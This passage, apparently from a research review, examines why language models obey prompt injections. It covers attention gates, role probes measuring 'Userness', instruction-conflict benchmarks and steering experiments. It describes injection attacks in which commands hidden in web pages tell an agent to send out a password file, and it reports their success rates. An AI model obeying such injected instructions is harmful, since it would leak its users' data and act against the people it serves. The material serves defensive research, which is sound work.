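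The learned gates are more informative. On AgentDojo, the most strongly trained gates and the multiplier of 0.09 had similar attack success rates, but the gated model completed about nine percentage points more tasks, so it kept more of its ability to use the text. Obeying an instruction in a tool's output and using the information there must therefore depend at least partly on different heads, or on the same heads to different degrees.

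### Heads that attend more to untrusted text

To describe what training did to each head, Shilov and colleagues compared two of its gates, the ones that control how trusted tokens attend to trusted and to untrusted text:

$$\Delta = \log G_{\text{trusted, trusted}} - \log G_{\text{trusted, untrusted}}$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the head shifts its attention away from untrusted text. The imaginary head J has a $\Delta$ of about +2.3 and head K about −1.1. In both real models, most heads resembled J and a minority resembled K. The largest shifts in Llama-3.3-70B were mostly in layers 15 to 40 and near the last ten layers, while those in GPT-OSS-20B were spread more evenly.

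The gates in a minority of heads increase attention to the text that contains injections. The researchers suspected that these heads help the model recognise an injection. To test this, they asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions. They switched off either the minority's gates or the majority's, returning those heads to their ordinary attention.

| Gates in use | Obeyed the injection and sent an email | Flagged the injection |
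|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only those that reduce attention to untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only those that increase it | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

With only the minority's gates, the model flagged injections about 2.5 times as often as the original model did. So attention to an injection can help a model recognise it as well as obey it. Someone who saw that these heads attended to the injected text could easily mistake this for the distraction effect that Hung and colleagues described, and expect the wrong outcome. The result also fits Qin and colleagues' finding that the heads that best reveal an injection are largely different from those that best predict whether it will succeed.

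The obedience results fit the usual explanation even less well, although they are weaker evidence. Increasing attention to untrusted text in the minority of heads reduced obedience about as much as decreasing attention to it in the majority. If this also held for stronger attacks, more attention to an injection in some heads would make the model less likely to follow it. But the original model obeyed fewer than 1% of these injections, which leaves little room to measure an improvement.

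The test doesn't prove that these heads detect injections in the original model. Training rewarded the model only for following the user, so the increase in flagging was a side effect. A useful comparison would raise attention to untrusted text in a random group of the same number of heads. If flagging rose just as much, the minority would have no special role.

The gates also have a practical drawback. With all of them in use, the model flagged 3.11% of injections, fewer than it did without any defence. A company that installed the gates would have an assistant that is harder to hijack but less likely to report an attempt, so the company might want a separate detector.

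### Whether a head has a fixed role

The gates on the minority of heads were the same in both conditions, but the model flagged 28.20% of injections when the other heads were ungated and 3.11% when they were gated. A head's contribution evidently depends on what the other heads are doing. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of dependence with a different method.

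Their gates multiply a head's whole output by a number $G$ between 0 and 1, giving $G\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$, and leave its attention weights $\alpha_t$ unchanged. They trained one gate per head to make correct answers as likely as possible, once with a slight pressure towards open gates and once with a slight pressure towards closed ones. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, and interferes if its gate closes despite the pressure to open. If the gate follows the pressure both times, the head makes no difference.

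Nam and colleagues repeated this ten times for each of three kinds of task on four Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Overall, 84.0% of heads helped or interfered in at least one repetition, but far fewer did so every time. On syntax problems, at most 1.5% of the heads in any model helped in every repetition. The models apparently contain several overlapping groups of heads that can each do the task, so whether a particular head matters depends on which others are available.

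They also looked for heads that a model uses to follow instructions. They gave a Llama model with 3 billion parameters simple tasks, such as turning a singular noun into a plural, either as a written instruction or as a series of examples. They then trained gates on five tasks to disable one format while preserving the other, and tested them on a sixth. For plurals, gates that disabled instructions cut accuracy from 98% to zero when the model had the instruction, but only from 98% to 92% when it had examples. Gates trained to disable examples were less selective, and also cut accuracy with the instruction from 98% to 21%.

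The separation held well in about half of the tasks. This gives some support to the idea behind *Heads of Security*, that a defence can target instruction-following heads without disrupting much else. However, these prompts contained no conflict between instructions, and the gates scaled each head's entire contribution. The results show that some heads are important for following instructions, but not that attention weights determine which instruction the model follows.

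### An effective place to intervene

Researchers often test a theory about where a model computes something by editing that place and checking that the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argued that this check is incomplete because it doesn't show that the edited component is necessary for the behaviour or the best one to edit. Wang and Veitch (2025) found an example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. Linear probes had picked out 16 of the 1,024 heads in a small model as containing information about truthfulness, and the best possible edit to these heads made the model about as truthful as retraining every head did.

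We can infer almost nothing from the edit's success about where the original model handled truthfulness. When Wang and Veitch edited 16 random heads in the same way, the results were often just as good. They also found five single heads, out of 24 they tried, where an edit worked as well.

This criticism applies only partly to *Heads of Security*. Wang and Veitch let their edits add new vectors to a head's output, which could carry information that the head never had. The gates can't add information. They weaken an injection by making the model collect less of some information it already had and more of other information. The gates are therefore better evidence than those edits that the route matters.

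Even so, training only had to find one setting of tens of thousands of gates that produced the right behaviour, and very different settings might have worked equally well. Retraining the gates several times on the same data would help to check this. If the same heads shifted their attention towards untrusted text each time, their role would be less likely to be an accident of one training run.

The results support the claim that attention is an effective place to enforce a boundary between trusted and untrusted text. This is a strong form of the control claim, because the learned gates held up better than SecAlign against attackers who adapted to the defence. The results do not explain why the original model obeyed an injection.

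As with attention steering, explaining the original failures would require comparing similar injections that the unmodified model obeyed and resisted. The comparison would show whether the heads with the largest gates attended to the two groups differently. The protection may not come only from what the final token attends to, because the gates act in every layer and linear probes show that the gated GPT-OSS-20B also represents the source of a text more accurately.

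### Models without explicit attention weights

The gates need an attention weight for each pair of tokens, and a growing number of models don't have one in every layer. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining (2026)* notes that Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Kimi K3 use full attention in only a minority of their layers. In the remaining layers, some models use ordinary attention over a limited window of recent tokens. Gates work there too, as they did in GPT-OSS-20B, which alternates between full and windowed attention.

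Other models, including Qwen3.5, use linear attention in most layers. Such a layer compresses the text so far into a fixed-size state, which it updates with each token. By the time the model answers, the state mixes trusted and untrusted text, and no number in it measures how much attention a particular token received. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that these layers would need a different kind of gate.

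A developer could still put gates on the remaining softmax layers. This might block much of an injection's influence, since *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that recalling distant text depends disproportionately on those layers. But the linear layers help determine what the softmax layers retrieve. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a short list of paired words and asked for the partner of one of them. They then replaced the output of three linear-attention layers, at the last position only, with the output from a prompt that asked about a different word. The model answered the other prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases, although the list and question in its own prompt hadn't changed.

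Disabling those three layers instead reduced the next softmax layer's attention to the correct pair from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly, because later softmax layers made up for the loss. The questions were simple lookups with no conflicting instructions. But if a hybrid model handles instructions similarly, untrusted text could influence what the softmax layers attend to without passing through any gate, and an analyst who checked only one layer's attention weights could miss where the answer came from.

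## Explanations from internal representations: perceived roles and conflict outcomes

An attention head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, so its weights depend on what earlier layers have represented at each position. If a head attends strongly to an instruction on a web page, it may be because the model has represented the instruction as coming from the user. Two studies from 2026 looked for an explanation in these earlier representations, using linear probes to read a model's internal vectors.

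### How a role probe works

The software that runs a chatbot surrounds each part of a conversation with role tags, special tokens that show whether the text comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models track these tags or infer the source of a text from other clues.

A probe trained on ordinary conversations might learn to recognise requests instead of tags, because text in user tags usually reads like a question or a request. The researchers therefore took 250 passages of neutral web text for each model and put every passage in each set of tags: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and its final answer. They trained the probe to identify the surrounding tags from the vectors at the words of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves. Since the words were the same in every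 version, the vectors could differ only because of the tags.

A probe could also have relied on position, since many reasoning models give their final answer after a block of reasoning, and so later in the sequence. To control for this, the researchers filled that block with random text of varying length and added matching filler to the start of the other versions. They accepted a probe only if it also worked on real conversations, a kind of text absent from its training data.

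For each token, the probe gives a probability for each role. Userness is the probability it gives to the user role:

$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user tags} \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at token $t$, usually in a middle layer. A Userness of 0.8 is the probe's estimate, not a measure of the model's confidence that the user wrote the text.

### Text that sounds like a user

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a short conversation with GPT-OSS-20B about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags in place, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. When they removed all the tags, this fell only to 83%. When they put the whole conversation in user tags, it was 85% again, and the reasoning's Userness was just 2%. Although the probe had learned only from tags, the style of the text was enough to produce the pattern it detects, even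 inside the wrong tags.

They then tested four models on 200 real conversations. The table shows the average Userness of the users' messages in their proper tags and in the tags for tool output, where a web page would normally appear.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
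| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

If the models had relied on the tags, the last column would be close to zero. Changing the tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points.

This test probably overstates the confusion in a real injection, because the tool tags contained only conversation. In 100 simulated attacks on an agent, commands hidden in web pages had an average Userness of 51%, and the probe assigned them a 33% probability of being tool output. This is still a serious failure to recognise the commands' source, though less complete than in the earlier test.

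For the system role, position mattered more than style. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe assigned untagged text at the start of the sequence an almost 100% probability of being a system prompt, but assigned only about 5% to a correctly tagged system prompt inserted 100 tokens later. The probe can't have learned this from its training examples, because their positions were matched across roles. Ye and colleagues suggest that this position effect explains why models give less priority to the later parts of long system prompts. They tested this in only one model.

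### Userness and the success of attacks

To test whether Userness predicts obedience, the researchers wrote 212 templates around one malicious command, which told an agent to send out a file of passwords. Some templates claimed that the command came from the user, some claimed that it came from a tool, and some added only irrelevant text. They hid the templates in Wikipedia pages, asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise the pages, and ran 1,000 attempts. They measured Userness only on the words of the command, which were the same in every template. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts with the lowest Userness and 70% of those with the highest.

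Templates that claimed to quote the user tended to produce higher Userness, so they might have been better attacks for some other reason. Ye and colleagues checked this with a logistic regression that included the claimed source:

$$\text{log-odds of success} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,C_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,C_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $U$ is Userness, which ranges from 0 to 1, and each $C$ is 1 if the template is presented as coming from that source and 0 otherwise. For a template presented as tool output, raising Userness from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate from about 17% to 69%. Userness therefore predicts success even among templates presented as coming from the same source.

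Even at the same Userness, this equation gives a template presented as quoting the user about 4.4 times the odds of success of one presented as tool output. Either the probe measures perceived role imperfectly, or the claimed source also affects the model in some other way.

These results support the predictive claim for perceived role about as well as the BASIS results support it for attention. In both cases, researchers recorded the outcome of each attack and predicted it from the prompt alone. But the Userness result comes from one model and one command. The researchers also changed the wording around the command rather than the internal representation, so a phrase such as "the following text is from the user" could raise Userness and independently make the model more obedient.

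Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell report in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026) that most leading closed models now resist an attack they designed to exploit role confusion, though apparently not because those models perceive roles correctly. They note that their method only works for roles that are linearly separable in a model's representations. All the models they tested clearly separated user from assistant, but fewer separated out the model's reasoning.

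In an outside comparison, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Attention Tracker distinguished successful attacks from harmless prompts better than a role probe did. Its AUROC was 0.949 on a Qwen model and 0.887 on a Gemma model, against 0.822 and 0.802 for the probe. The comparison isn't a fair test, because the probe measured how much the injected text resembled a system prompt, while Ye and colleagues' theory of agent attacks concerns resemblance to user text.

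### Forty-one conflicts and a same-channel control

Role probes show where text seems to come from. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, by Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, examines whether a model's internal state shows which of two conflicting instructions it will follow.

Its benchmark has 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain English, and a program checks which one the model followed. All eight models followed a single instruction at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt conflicted with the user's instruction, the share of answers following the system prompt ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96% in the most compliant model.

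A low share might mean that the model prefers the later of any two instructions, which here is the user's, rather than that it gives the system prompt too little authority. The researchers therefore ran a same-channel control, with both instructions in the user's message. They subtracted the compliance rate in this control from the rate when one instruction was in the system prompt. For example, suppose a model follows the first of two instructions 40% of the time when both are in the user's message. If it follows that instruction 70% of the time when it is in the system prompt, the effect of the system channel is 0.30. If it follows it only 25% of the time, the effect is −0.15.

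Putting an instruction in the system prompt made three models less likely to follow it, with effects of −0.29 in Llama-3.1-8B, −0.26 in Llama-3.3-70B and −0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B. The effect in Gemma-3-27B was only +0.02, as expected for a model that has no separate system role and whose software puts the system prompt in the user's turn. But it also commented on the contradiction in 34% of its answers, more often than any other model, so detecting a conflict evidently doesn't ensure that a model resolves it in the intended way.

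Studies of attention could use the same control. If a head attends more to the user's instruction than to the system prompt, the cause could be the instruction's source or its later position. Putting both instructions in one message, in the same order, would help distinguish these causes.

### Reading the outcome before the answer

The researchers then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using the vector at the last token of the prompt. The model followed the system prompt in half of the cases and the user in the other half. The best probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each outcome) of 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 0.49.

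A classifier without access to the model's internal state is a fairer baseline for the probe than guessing. Given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction's wording, and which instruction was in the system prompt, this classifier scored 0.80, because models follow some instructions much more often than others, whatever their source. The probe scored 17 percentage points higher.

Zeng had already found that probes could predict the outcome of such conflicts in the same model from about layer 10 of 32, with an AUC above 0.89. The probes may have achieved this partly by detecting the type of conflict, because surface features also predict the outcome well.

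The best probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.951, compared with 0.750 from surface features, and the best for GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.930, compared with 0.770. But these probes used vectors from the answer, not the prompt. The GPT-OSS-20B probe used the first token the model generated, and the Qwen probe used the last. By the end of an answer in JSON, a probe may only be detecting that the model has written JSON. The Llama result is much better evidence that a probe can read the outcome before the model starts answering.

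The probes also didn't detect a general signal for obeying the system prompt. Probes trained on one category of conflict and tested on another had an average balanced accuracy of 0.50 in Qwen and 0.56 in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 when trained and tested on the same category. So the probes seem to have learned mostly how particular kinds of conflict turn out.

### Readable information that the model may not use

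A model can represent something without acting on it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* describes an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, in which a probe correctly flagged an injection in 634 turns. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. The paper also cites a case in which the length, position or appearance of the text could explain a probe's success at detecting injections.

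Probes therefore need the same causal test as attention weights. *How Language Models Choose Sides* replaces the residual stream $h$ at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B with $h + \alpha v$ while the model generates its answer, where $v$ is a direction from a probe and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The paper tests this on four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and starting with "Hello" or "Greetings".

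They had to count only coherent answers because, with one direction, the program scored the model at 27.6% compliance even though 98.3% of its answers were repetitive loops.

| Direction added at layer 12 | Compliance with the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Average of four probes, one per conflict, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| The same average, strength 7 | 0.530 |
| Each of the four probes alone, strength 5 | 0.11–0.26 |
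| Direction that best separated the two outcomes | 0.156 |

Pushing the model along the average direction quadrupled compliance. Pushing equally hard along the individual probes' directions did much less, so the gain can't be due only to disturbing the model. Pushing along the direction that best separated the outcomes barely increased compliance and also caused refusals and repetition.

A direction can be good for reading information from a model but poor for steering its behavior. For example, suppose the model's vectors have only two dimensions and later layers use only the first to choose between the instructions.

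| | Average difference between the two outcomes | Standard deviation within each outcome | Accuracy of a probe using only this dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 4 | 4 | 69% |
| Dimension 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 98% |

The second dimension differs much less between the outcomes, but it varies so little within each outcome that it separates them almost perfectly. A method designed to separate the outcomes will therefore rely almost entirely on this dimension. However, pushing the model along it has no effect on the choice, and a push of 7 would be more than 17 times the natural difference of 0.4 between the outcomes. In a real model, such an unnatural state might well produce repetition or refusals.

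The actual method for finding the best-separating direction favours dimensions with little variation in this way. It and two other standard methods produced very different directions in Llama-3.1-8B. The average cosine similarities between them were 0.022, 0.069 and 0.296, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a direction is unique, or that the model uses it.

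### How far the steering result goes

In the list and greeting conflicts, steering worked whichever instruction was in the system prompt, whereas a vector that simply favoured bulleted lists would have worked in only one of the two arrangements. In the other two conflicts, steering worked in only one arrangement. It made the model write plain English when the system prompt asked for it, but hardly ever made the model write JSON.

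Zeng's earlier attempt to steer the same model failed this test. When the system prompt asked for fewer than 5 words and the user for more than 30, the added vector shortened the answer. When Zeng swapped the instructions, the vector still shortened the answer, which was now what the user had asked for. Zeng concluded that the vector strengthened instruction following regardless of role, but a vector that shortened answers whatever the instructions would give the same results.

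Some of the answers counted as successful in *How Language Models Choose Sides* were also poor. One system prompt required the present tense, while the user asked for ways to save money and demanded an answer in the past tense. At a steering strength of 5, the model wrote in the future tense that the user would "not be able to find any practical ways" to save money. The program counted this as obeying the system prompt because it judges tense mainly by counting past-tense verbs and treats their absence as present tense.

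More importantly, the steering evidence comes from one model and four conflicts, and the four probes behind the successful direction came from those same conflicts. The researchers haven't shown that this direction would work on the other 37 conflicts, and the poor transfer between categories in the other two models is a reason to doubt that it would. All 41 conflicts concern features such as format, wording and style, so the results may not apply to an order to leak a file.

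As with attention steering, the intervention's success doesn't explain why the model originally disobeyed, because the intervention may have changed the representations by much more than they naturally differ between obedient and disobedient cases.

### Whether perceived role or attention comes first

The role account and the attention account may describe different stages of the same process. Suppose $u$ is a direction in the residual stream that raises Userness, and the vector at an injected word moves a distance $\delta$ along it. If we ignore layer normalisation, the word's attention score in a later head changes by

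$$\Delta s = \frac{\delta\,(q \cdot W_K u)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $W_K$ is the matrix that the head uses to compute keys. If $\Delta s$ is 0.92, the word's attention weight becomes about 2.5 times as large relative to the other words. The model would then attend to the injection because it perceived the injection as coming from the user. But if $q \cdot W_K u$ is zero, perceived role has no direct effect on that head's attention, however easily a probe can read it.

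Perceived role might also explain the outcome even when the attention weights are identical. The head computes its value vectors from the same residual stream, so a change in Userness might alter what the head copies from a word without altering how much it attends to that word.

However, the model needs attention to perceive a role. A role tag is a separate token from the words it applies to, and in a standard transformer only attention can carry information from one position to another. Detecting style that depends on several words also requires attention. Early heads must therefore collect information about the source of a text before later heads can respond to its perceived role. "The model attended to the injection" and "the model took the injection for the user's request" could both be correct, with each describing different layers.

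The gated version of GPT-OSS-20B provides some evidence that attention affects perceived role. Shilov and colleagues trained role probes on the model with and without their gates and tested them on AgentDojo. The original model did not represent tool output as tool output. With the gates, the probes identified tool output much more accurately across layers, and the Userness of injected text fell. Training hadn't rewarded the model for either change.

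At least part of this has a simpler explanation. When the researchers trained the probes for the gated model, they labelled the text in tool tags as untrusted, as they would in normal use. The gates therefore processed that text differently from the same text in user tags. The probes may have detected this difference in the vectors even if the rest of the model did not use it. Shilov and colleagues claim only that better role perception correlates with robustness.

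An experiment that edits the two stages separately could establish the order. Researchers could take two prompts of equal length that contain the same malicious command in different templates. For example, the model might obey the command in the first prompt, where its Userness is 0.7, and resist it in the second, where its Userness is 0.2. In the second prompt, they would shift the vectors at the command in a middle layer until its Userness was 0.7, without changing the text. If the model still resisted, that would suggest that the probe can read Userness but the model does not use it, or that the probe's direction is poor for steering.

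If the model now obeyed, the researchers would repeat the edit while holding the attention weights in all later layers at their original values. If the model went back to resisting, perceived role must work by changing attention. If it still obeyed, perceived role must also be able to act through the value vectors or the MLP layers. The researchers would also need to add random vectors of the same size as a control, and to copy the later attention weights from the first prompt into the second while holding the command's Userness at 0.2. If the model then obeyed, changing attention would be enough to make it obey without changing perceived role.

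The gates allow an easier test of part of this. Each head has separate gates for tokens inside the tool output, so researchers could reset only those and keep the gates that limit how much the answer attends to the injected text. The model would then process that text almost as it did originally, and the text's Userness should return to roughly its original level. If the model still resisted the attack, lower Userness would not be necessary for the protection. If the attack succeeded again, changes in how the model processes the injected text would have helped stop it, and the change in perceived role would be a good candidate for the one responsible.
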